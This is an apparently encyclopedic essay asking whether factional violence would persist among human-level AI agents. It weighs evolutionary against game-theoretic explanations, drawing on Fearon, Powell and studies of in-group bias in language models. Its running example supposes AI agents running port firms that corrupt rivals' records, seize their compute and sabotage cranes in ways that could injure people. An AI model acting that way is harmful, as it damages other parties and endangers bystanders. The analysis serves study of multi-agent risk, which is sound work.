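# Whether factional violence would persist among human-level AI agents

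## The question and the two main explanations of group violence

Factional violence is violence between lasting subgroups of a larger society, such as clans, gangs, political parties, ethnic blocs or rival wings of an army. Researchers disagree about whether it would continue in a society where human-level AI systems did much of the work. This disagreement goes back to an older one about why people fight in groups. One explanation is that humans evolved instincts to divide people into "us" and "them". The other is that people keep facing situations where alliances are useful, nobody can enforce promises and the balance of power shifts. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, but they could easily face the same situations.

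Simon DeDeo, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies social behaviour with computer models, took up the question in Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* (September 2017). He and his colleague John Miller had let very simple programs evolve while playing a game of cooperation and cheating. The programs that took over cooperated with their own copies and attacked everything else. These programs had no biology, and DeDeo suggested that tribalism might be "a natural malfunction of any cognitive system, silicon or carbon", to be treated as we treat cancer or the flu. Many readers objected to "malfunction", telling him that tribalism works. He replied in Nautilus' *When Did Tribalism Get To Be So Fashionable?* (2017) that his dominant tribes had also wrecked themselves, once small copying errors stopped their members from recognising one another.

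The opposing intuition is that fighting is wasteful and that clever enough agents would see this and settle. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example, which the online forum LessWrong quotes in its entry on *value handshakes*. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets another that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, either could lose and be wiped out. Even the winner would have used resources on weapons that it could have used for its own goal, and it might be left too weak to hold off a third party. Both would therefore do better to trade. DeDeo accepts something similar for perfectly rational machines, which he puts at the opposite end of a spectrum from his own crude ones. Human-level AI systems would sit somewhere between the two ends, so neither picture is much of a guide to how they would behave.

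It also isn't obvious that agents who see that conflict is wasteful would manage to avoid it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational actors would ever behave in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. One claim they examine is that capability alone would not stop artificial general intelligences from doing so.

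### Favouritism, factions, hostility and violence

Suppose AI systems run the shipping firms that use a port. They negotiate contracts for berths, allocate cranes and fuel, and enforce the port's rules. Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. Violence in such a port could consist of wiping a rival's booking records, seizing its fuel or computing capacity, or sabotaging the cranes it depends on. It could also include injuring or killing people, since cranes swing containers over their heads.

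The literature on AI often uses the broader word "conflict." Hammond and colleagues apply it to any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash and partly coincide, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would help at least one party and hurt none. This definition includes wars and lawsuits, but also the overfishing of a lake by boats that never touch one another. It can also exclude violence. If one agent robs a helpless rival of everything without losing anything itself, the outcome counts as efficient, because any alternative that helped the victim would leave the robber worse off. A finding about "conflict" among AI agents may therefore not be about violence, and readers have to check what the agents did.

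Several things could happen in the port short of an attack:

1. An agent that allocates berths gives slightly better slots to agents from its own developer. This is in-group favouritism: better treatment for members of one's own group than for others.
2. Those agents vote together on the port's rules, month after month, whatever the rule happens to be. They are now a faction, a lasting subgroup whose members side with one another against the rest.
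3. They turn down a profitable contract because an outsider would profit from it too. This is hostility: they will pay to see the others do badly.
4. They corrupt the outsider's records. Only now has there been violence.

The sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in 1906 that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders grow together because both come from the same struggle over scarce resources. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, collected evidence against this view. In her study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost every group rated itself above all the others on qualities such as trustworthiness, friendliness and honesty, but how highly a group thought of itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from outsiders. In laboratory studies, too, people sorted into groups by an arbitrary label give more of a good thing to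 their own group, but this bias nearly disappears when they have to hand out something unpleasant. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, argue that favouritism plausibly matters more than hostility as a basis for discrimination in the contemporary United States.

Hostility also doesn't reliably lead to violence. Brewer observes that groups have lived in mutual contempt for long periods without going to war, because contempt and disgust lead people to avoid one another. She attributes the change from loyalty to hatred largely to real or imagined threats to a group's resources or political power. She cites a study of Black South Africans that fits this account fairly well. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English whites or whites in general.

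The steps on this list also don't have to happen in order. Two agents can fight without belonging to factions, and a coalition can raid an outsider that none of its members dislikes. The second case can look like a technicality among people, because some anger is usually involved, but it may be the one to worry about among machines. If a language model awards an extra point to its own group in an experiment, that is evidence of favouritism, but any conclusion about sabotage would need quite different evidence. Similarly, showing that AI agents bear no grudges would not show that they won't harm one another.

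### The psychological explanation

The fullest early statement of the evolutionary view is *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (1988), by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. They observe that a war, unlike a fight between two individuals, needs a great deal of cooperation, because each side has to assemble, hold together, and share out risks and rewards. They argue that this is why war is so rare among animals. A single male elephant seal, for example, can keep a group of females from many rivals. Two of the excluded males could presumably beat him by acting together, but they never do. At the time, Tooby and Cosmides knew of only two vertebrate species, humans and common chimpanzees, in which coalitions of more than four males fought each other, though they thought pygmy chimpanzees and dolphins might belong on the list.

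On this account, the seals lack the mental abilities needed to sustain a coalition. A coalition breaks down unless its members can identify those who share the winnings without sharing the risk, and can punish or exclude them. This is hard to do with several partners at once and incomplete information. Tooby and Cosmides propose that a few species evolved specialised mental programs for it, and that the human ones still shape how people think and feel about rival groups.

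They also offer an explanation of why men can be so eager for war. Suppose a coalition is certain to win, nobody knows in advance which members will die, and the survivors divide the gains fairly. Suppose also that access to females limits male reproduction. Then the survivors take over the mating opportunities of the dead, and the average number of offspring per member doesn't fall, even if many members are killed. Natural selection works on such averages, so it would favour males who readily join in when their side looks much stronger.

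Tooby's short later essay, *Coalitional Instincts*, extends this to everyday group life. Tooby argues that ancestral humans without a coalition were at everyone else's mercy, so the urge to belong comes before any particular reason for belonging. Groups then favour odd or exaggerated beliefs as signs of loyalty, because outsiders might also say things that are true and useful, so saying them doesn't show loyalty.

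If this explanation is right, replacing people with AI agents should remove much group violence, unless something else recreated the motives behind it. An AI agent has no mates to gain and no ancestors who survived by joining the bigger band, so it should have no evolved craving to belong, need to test others' loyalty or appetite for a winnable war.

However, Tooby's essay explains that coalitional instincts were useful because two can beat one, and three can beat two. This was as true for elephant seals as for chimpanzees, but the seals can't organise a coalitional war, so they don't fight one. Tooby and Cosmides insisted that general intelligence could not supply the missing skill, but an AI system that can negotiate contracts and track who has contributed what already has it, by assumption, from some source. Human-level AI agents would therefore be able to organise coalitional war but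 would lack the human appetite for it, so whether they fought would depend on whether they had reasons to.

### The structural explanation

If the structural explanation is right, human-level AI agents would fight at least sometimes, because any agent with something to gain or lose would face the incentives that lead people to fight. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it.

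Two of the shipping firms, A and B, meet just once. Each can cooperate by leaving the other's systems alone, or defect by sabotaging them. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A doesn't know what B will do, but defecting is better for A either way. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

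Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both firms defect, each gets 1, and a firm that switches to cooperation alone drops to 0. Every other outcome is unstable. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and either can get 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and can raise that to 1 by defecting too. Neither firm has to dislike the other for both to defect.

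DeDeo's claim about perfectly rational machines directly challenges this reasoning. He argues that two such machines facing the same problem must choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are 3, 3 and 1, 1, and each machine will make the choice that leads to the better one. Hammond and colleagues explain that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. In the Nash argument, each player instead treats the other's choice as fixed while considering its own. Decision theorists still dispute which argument is correct. Even if DeDeo is right, his argument applies only to players that are very similar and know it, which might not be true of firms that run systems from different developers.

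If the two firms promised to cooperate but nobody enforced the promise, the numbers in the table would stay the same. In the version of the story in Inference's *At Lunch with Freeman Dyson*, the two prisoners had promised not to betray each other. Each then worked through the cases, betrayed the other and got three years.

A similar difficulty can prevent peace between parties who both want it. Say that A and B are equally strong today and share the port's fuel depot equally. Next year B will open its own power station and become far stronger. Both would rather go on sharing for good than fight, and B offers to do so. But next year B would gain by taking the whole depot, and neither A nor any court could stop it. A can foresee this, so it may attack now, while it still has a chance. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them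 would later gain by breaking it. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to reach or keep a deal, also has other explanations for war. The parties may misjudge or misrepresent their strength, or they may be contesting something that they can't divide. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, from a textbook on AI risk, applies these explanations to AI agents.

None of this explains factions, because a two-player game has no groups. Tooby's arithmetic gives a reason for them to form, which is that allies are worth having wherever attack is possible. Agents without any instinct for coalitions could still work that out.

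This prediction differs sharply from the psychological one. If AI systems replaced people but the situation stayed the same, violence should persist. It should fall if the port gained a reliable court or firms gained some means to bind themselves, whoever runs the firms. AI societies would not necessarily be as violent as human ones, though. Hammond and colleagues think advanced AI systems may be able to make promises credible in ways that people can't, which would also change the situation.

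### Human habits without human evolution

The contrast so far assumes that a machine without our evolutionary history also lacks our instincts. This is doubtful for systems trained on human writing, which may have picked up group behaviour by imitation.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 language models by having each write two thousand sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across all the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human-written web text of the kind used for training, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%. The 2025 version, published in *Nature Computational Science*, extended the test to 77 models.

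The study's stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Hu and colleagues trained several of the models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures for these models rose from 86% to 361% and from 82% to 550%. When the researchers removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts before training GPT-2, a small model, its biases were about the same as the original model's or lower. This is good evidence that the text is responsible for the biases. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, also names training data as the likely source.

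It is unclear how much this bears on violence, since the models only wrote sentences. In web text, "we" is often a business advertising itself (one model wrote about "a group of talented young people"), which would make "we" sentences positive for reasons that have little to do with group loyalty. The models were also from the generation of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and those further trained to follow instructions generally showed weaker biases than those without that training. The study does establish that a system can pick up a human bias towards "us" from training on text alone.

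Hammond and colleagues describe another way machines could acquire such dispositions. If developers train or select agents by how well they do relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, the agents may become vengeful or spiteful towards outsiders, much as humans plausibly did through evolution. The agents would then have something like a coalitional psychology without having learned it from human text.

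In principle, these two explanations can be told apart. If imitation is the cause, group behaviour should change with the training text, even when the payoffs stay the same. If incentives are the cause, it should change with the payoffs, and models with quite different training should end up acting alike. In practice, an agent that sides with others who share its label may be doing something simpler than either explanation suggests. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which put eight language-model agents into two arbitrarily named groups, attributes most of what looks like group identity to conformity, meaning that the agents copied the behaviour they had observed and used the labels to apply it to agents they had not met.

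## Why rational agents fight when a deal would leave both better off

The two shipping firms in the prisoner's dilemma met just once. Firms that share a port meet every day, so a firm that sabotages its neighbour risks being sabotaged in return.

### Repeated games

Firms A and B play the same game repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both care somewhat less about later rounds than about the present one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes in the next round, δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on. δ can represent impatience or the chance that the firms will meet again.

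Suppose that each firm cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A firm that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. A firm that defects gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later round, and the later losses outweigh the gain only if the firm cares enough about them. The threat is also credible, because mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of each single round.

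So two patient firms can keep the peace without a court. This argument can fail if both firms know which round is the last. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the first round. But *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that a long but finite game can come close to the cooperative outcomes of an open-ended one if the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

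The folk theorem of their title got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the port, either firm can always secure 1 a round by defecting. Any achievable pair of average payoffs above 1 can therefore result from an equilibrium, and mutual sabotage forever is also an equilibrium.

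Some of these equilibria let one side exploit the other. Suppose B cooperates in every round, A cooperates in odd rounds and sabotages B in even ones, and both will defect forever if either deviates. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If both firms value the next round at 85% or more of the present one, neither gains by deviating, so B keeps tolerating the sabotage to avoid permanent mutual defection.

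This makes the theorem a weak guide to what patient agents will do. Rasmusen (1992) shows that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. The firms could therefore sabotage each other for a hundred days without being irrational or hating each other, or start doing so after a hundred quiet days.

Repeated interaction also can't sustain cooperation if the first blow is fatal. The political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so the threat that kept the shipping firms cooperating is missing, however much the gunslingers care about the future.

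### The bargaining range

If both sides would lose lives or resources by fighting, they could both do better by agreeing in advance to something like the result they expect from a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them. He argues that many explanations of war give only reasons why a side might find fighting attractive, and not reasons why it couldn't have got as much by bargaining.

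In his model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as the port's fuel depot. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, which reflect how much each cares about the prize as well as the damage. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Now let A have a share x of the prize in peace, and B the rest. If neither minds nor enjoys risk for its own sake, A prefers the deal to war when x is more than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both prefer peace whenever

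p − cA < x < p + cB.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so such a deal always exists if fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both.

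A deal that both sides prefer to war exists even when one side is much stronger and would do well out of a war. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, A would win 80% of the time, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.7 from war, but B would concede up to 0.9 to avoid it. The lack of a government over the two sides is not enough to explain why they fight either. It leaves A free to attack, but A can still accept a good offer.

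Fearon assumes that a true probability of victory exists, even if the two sides estimate it differently. He also assumes that neither side would prefer an even chance of winning everything or nothing to a certain half of the prize, and that they can divide the prize in any proportion. He finds three things that could still keep rational sides from a deal: private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, commitment problems, and prizes that, contrary to the last assumption, nobody can divide.

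### Private information and bluffing

Suppose both sides know that A would win a war half the time and that the harm to A from fighting would be 0.1. The harm to B would be either 0.1 or 0.4. B knows which, while A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A demand for 0.6 is safe because B will accept it even if its costs are low. A demand for 0.9 works only if B's costs are high. If they are low, B fights, and the war is worth 0.4 to A. The two cases are equally likely, so demanding 0.9 is worth half of 0.9 plus half of 0.4, or 0.65, which is more than 0.6. A rational A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of a war that neither side wanted.

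B wants A to believe that B's costs are low whether or not they are, so A learns nothing when B says so. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A picks its demands at random. To convince A, B has to do something it would be unwilling to do if its costs were high, such as mobilising troops, and such actions can themselves lead to war.

He finds this pattern in July 1914. On the 21st, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the Germans discounted the warning. He also finds the pattern in 1904, when Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his own side had an even chance if it attacked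 at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Sharing that intelligence might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

This explanation fits long wars less well. Robert Powell, another political scientist, points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that after a few years of fighting each side knows fairly well what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also thinks the explanation fits 1939 poorly. In the standard models, a side that knows exactly what its rival would settle for always prefers to concede it, because conceding leaves it better off than fighting. But the more the British learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing they were to meet them. Days before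 the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. Two princes can't both sit on the same throne, and two ships can't use one berth at once. If every possible settlement gives one side less than it expects from war, that side will fight.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because a side that gives up the object can usually get something else in return. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families.

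Powell's general objection is that a lottery can leave both sides better off than war even when they cannot divide the prize. Suppose A and B both want a single berth, worth 1 to each of them. War would give it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, and would destroy a fifth of its value, so war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. If they instead draw lots with the same odds, the berth keeps its full value, and the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both therefore prefer the draw to war.

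If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result and 0.32 by fighting, so it fights, and A knew beforehand that it would. Powell compares this with a contract dispute in which arbitration would be cheaper than a trial. Arbitration is of little use if the loser can still go to court or ignore the ruling. Peace fails because nobody can make the agreement binding, so Powell concludes that indivisibility is a kind of commitment problem and that rational war has two basic causes rather than three.

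### When power is about to shift

In the earlier example, B is the growing firm that would soon be strong enough to seize the fuel depot. A and B share the depot for two periods, and it is worth 1 in each. A's probability of winning a war is 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. A war in either period reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the depot from then on. Payoffs in the second period count as much as those in the first.

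If A attacks immediately, it has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 2. After subtracting the 0.1 that each side loses by fighting, A's expected gain from the war is 1.5 and B's is 0.3.

If A waits, B will be strong in the second period, when a war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B. B will therefore insist on keeping at least 0.7, leaving A at most 0.3. In the first period, B can offer A at most the whole depot, worth 1. Peace therefore gives A at most 1.3 on terms that B will honour.

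| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Best peace for A that B would honour | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| A split that nobody can enforce | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The deal in the last row leaves both sides better off than war. B would hand over the whole depot in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second. But in the second period, B would keep only 0.4 by honouring the deal and could get 0.7 by fighting. A expects B to fight and therefore attacks, even though both sides know all the numbers and neither has misjudged the other.

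Whether A attacks depends on how far the balance of power shifts. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, B would later concede up to 0.6, A could get 1.6 from peace, and A would have no reason to attack. Powell's general condition is that the sides fight when the rising side's gain in power over one period is larger than what war would waste. In the original example, B's value of fighting rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while a war now would waste 0.2.

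Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though Fearon thinks that such fears mostly act together with other causes. In 1914, alarm at Russia's growing army seems to have made Germany much readier to risk war, but Germany apparently still hoped that Russia would back down.

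The rising side can sometimes defuse the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European diplomats, for example, customarily expected a state that gained territory to let the others gain some too.

Concessions can themselves shift power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In a later model of Fearon's, described by Powell, the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights if each small concession shifts the odds of victory only slightly. War requires a concession that moves the odds in a jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's own version, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a jump of about 25 percentage points is enough to guarantee fighting between patient sides.

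Peace can also fail because deterrence is too expensive. Most of these models treat weapons as free. Powell notes that if a side must stay heavily armed forever to deter its rival, it may prefer to try once to eliminate that rival. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship.

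### The advantage of striking first

A deal can collapse if the balance of power depends on who moves first, as it probably would if one shipping firm could disable the other's systems with a surprise attack. This can happen even if the balance doesn't change over the years.

Let A win with probability pf if it strikes first and ps if B does. A will leave the peace alone only if its share x is at least pf − cA. If B strikes first, it wins with probability 1 − ps, so it will hold back only if 1 − x is at least 1 − ps − cB, which means that x can be at most ps + cB. A share that satisfies both exists only if pf − cA is no more than ps + cB. Rearranged, no deal holds when

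pf − ps > cA + cB.

The left side is how much A's chance of winning depends on attacking first, and the right side is the joint cost of war. If the chance of winning is 0.7 for the side that strikes first and 0.3 for the side that strikes second, and war costs each side 0.1, then A needs at least 0.6 of the prize to have no reason to attack. B needs the same, so no split can satisfy both. If they split the prize equally, peace gives A 0.5, a surprise attack gives it 0.6, being surprised gives it 0.2, and a war that both start at once, with even odds, gives it 0.4. These payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition won't sustain peace because the winner eliminates the loser.

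Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Powell with showing that a first-strike advantage amounts to a large, rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back today gives its opponent the advantage of surprise.

Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July, and they saw political drawbacks to moving first right to the end. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, so that bluffing and other bargaining problems are more likely to end in war. His judgement is based on armies that took days or weeks to mobilise, so it may not apply well to attacks that take seconds.

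### The security dilemma and the Hobbesian trap

In a security dilemma, one side's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. If A arms to defend itself and B can't tell that the arms are only for defence, B arms too, and A then feels threatened. In the extreme version, the Hobbesian trap, each side attacks only because it expects the other to attack. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes listed this kind of distrust as one of three principal causes of quarrel, alongside competition and glory.

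Fear of being attacked can lead agents to fight even when the first-strike condition fails. Suppose again that the deal is an equal split, but A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first, 0.5 if both strike together and 0.4 if it strikes second, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Peace is then worth 0.5 to A and a surprise attack only 0.45, so A does better by not attacking if B is peaceful. But if B is about to attack, A gets 0.35 by attacking too and 0.25 by waiting. Since A loses 0.05 by attacking a peaceful B and 0.10 by waiting when B attacks, it should attack once it thinks the chance of B attacking is above one in three.

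Fearon doubts explanations of this sort when both sides are known to prefer peace. Each side then needs only reassurance about the other's plans, and he finds it far-fetched that two states couldn't provide that by talking. He also notes that the usual statement of the security dilemma never explains why the frightened sides don't bargain. This is a good objection, but it depends on each side knowing what the other wants. If some possible opponents would prefer to attack, they would give the same reassurances as the peaceful ones. Doubt about motives can then lead to fighting, as doubt about costs did in the bluffing example.

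The MIT political scientist Barry Posen applied the security dilemma to groups inside collapsing states in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993). When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, neighbouring ethnic groups had no government to protect them and had to defend themselves, much as states do. They had few heavy weapons, so their strength lay largely in the solidarity of their fighters. A group that revived its national feeling to defend itself therefore also became better at attacking, and its neighbours couldn't tell which it intended. They looked for clues in history, and Serbs in Croatia remembered what a Croatian fascist regime had done to Serbs in the Second World War.

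Geography could then give a group reason to move first. Members who lived in pockets surrounded by another group were hard to defend, and waiting to rescue them might mean arriving too late. Groups had also inherited unequal shares of the old state's weapons, so some had a temporary military advantage to exploit. Posen thought these pressures helped explain the war between Serbs and Croats, and that they were weaker between Russia and Ukraine, partly because of the nuclear weapons then on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine had given up those weapons by 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

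In Posen's account, national feeling matters chiefly as a military resource and as evidence about what a neighbour might do. He takes the existing groups as given, so his argument can explain why Serbs and Croats feared each other once the state had gone, but not why fear divided people along that line rather than another.

### What the model assumes and leaves out

These derivations assume nothing peculiar to human psychology. A has to prefer more of the prize to less, estimate its chances, count its costs and look ahead. It doesn't have to be angry, proud or loyal. Even the "fear" in the Hobbesian trap is only a probability above one in three. This is why Clifton and colleagues can apply the same reasoning to AI systems.

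The derivations assume that each side is a single actor with one set of gains and losses. Fearon acknowledges this. Leaders may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, and he considers this a very important cause of war but sets it aside. Powell shows what can happen without the assumption. For example, suppose a ruling faction keeps 90% of whatever its country has and gives 10% to a rival faction. It has a 50% chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. The country would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

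War is worth 0.48 to the country as a whole, and the enemy would concede as much as 0.68 to avoid it. But the ruling faction might lose power after accepting that peace, so the peace is worth only 0.34 to the faction. It chooses war, which is worth about 0.39 to it because victory would probably keep it in office. Both factions would gain if the rival could promise to look after the rulers once they had lost power, but nobody can enforce such a promise. Leaders' private gains complicate the model without requiring new psychology, because the failure is another commitment problem, this time inside the country.

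Misperception is harder to fit into Fearon's account. On a strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information should form the same estimate of who would win. People often don't, and Fearon offers some evidence against his own mechanism. If leaders were rationally uncertain about relative strength, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of victory. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in an international crisis, although they often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He concedes that ordinary limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about power than secret information does, but argues that nobody can tell how much error contributes to war without first working out what error-free actors would do. Better reasoners would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the actors in the power-shift and first-strike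 examples fight without making any.

Other critics object that the model predicts little. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already accepted part of this, since secrets and the lack of a world government are always present and wars are not. The models can still show what raises the risk, such as a faster shift in power or smaller losses from fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev add that the usual account of commitment problems explains how a war starts but not how fighting could solve them without destroying one side.

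The last omission matters most for the psychological explanation of group violence. Fearon assumes that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake, and a taste for vengeance violates that assumption. Suppose A gets an extra benefit v from hurting B in a war. War is now worth p − cA + v to A, while B will still concede no more than p + cB. No deal is possible when v is greater than cA + cB. If the costs are 0.1 each, A would have to value revenge at more than a fifth of the prize for the taste alone to rule out every deal, though a weaker taste still narrows the range of deals.

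Behaviour that looks vengeful may also have a strategic explanation. The firms in the repeated game punished a defector forever without wanting it to suffer, and Fearon suggests that a small nation such as the Finns or the Chechens may fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subdue. An observer would struggle to tell this from hatred while the fighting lasted. The difference should show when nobody else is watching and the two sides will never meet again, because revenge then has no strategic benefit and only an agent that wanted it for its own sake would still accept the losses.

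## Why alliances form, break up and turn on outsiders

Two sides that know their chances in a war can always find a division that both prefer to fighting, even if one of them would later break it. With three sides, there may be no division that all of them will keep to, because whatever they agree, two of them may be able to take the third's share and split it.

### Dividing a prize by majority

Suppose firms A, B and C all need the port's cranes, which run for 100 hours a week, and any two of the firms can decide who gets them. If the firms start with equal shares of about 33 hours, A and B can take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 60 hours and keep 40. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C 50 and keeps the other 50, leaving A with nothing.

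Every possible division has this weakness. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by acting alone the core, and in this game the core is empty. To see why, call the three shares a, b and c. A pair that holds less than 100 hours between them can vote itself the full 100, so a division is safe only if every pair already holds 100:

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100, b + c ≥ 100.

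Adding these conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300. But the three shares add up to 100, so the left side is only 200. No division meets all three conditions, so the firm left out of an alliance can always win over one of the allies by offering it a larger share. This is true even though no firm has a secret and none is growing stronger than the rest.

In practice the bidding has to stop at some pair, but the payoffs don't determine which, because all three possible pairs earn the same amount. Habit or a visible label might decide it. If A and B run systems from the same developer, each might expect the other to favour that pairing, and C could be left out week after week even though neither of them dislikes it. A faction could form this way among agents that have no desire to form one, although the empty core only allows this and doesn't cause it.

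Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, describes a model of stability by the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook, in which countries hold resources and a coalition with more than half of the total can seize the rest. The core, meaning the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn, is empty unless one country holds exactly half. Niou and Ordeshook therefore asked when a threatened country could save itself with a counter-threat. It can if it is "essential", meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any member left. Suppose three countries hold 33 units each and a fourth holds 1. Any two of the large countries can win, and adding the small one never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The small country therefore has nothing to offer a protector, and the others can safely divide its resources.

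### When the winners can turn on each other

A firm that loses this week's vote on the cranes can bid again next week. Joining an alliance is riskier if losing is permanent and the winners can then turn on one another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this situation. Its players have different amounts of power, and any group with more than half the power of those still present can eliminate the others. The survivors share the prize in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to eliminate more players afterwards, which is the commitment problem again.

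Take three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them have a majority.

| Alliance | First it removes | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 removes 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 removes 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 removes 4 |

If any two of the three allied to eliminate the third, the stronger ally would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so no alliance forms and all three survive without trusting or liking one another.

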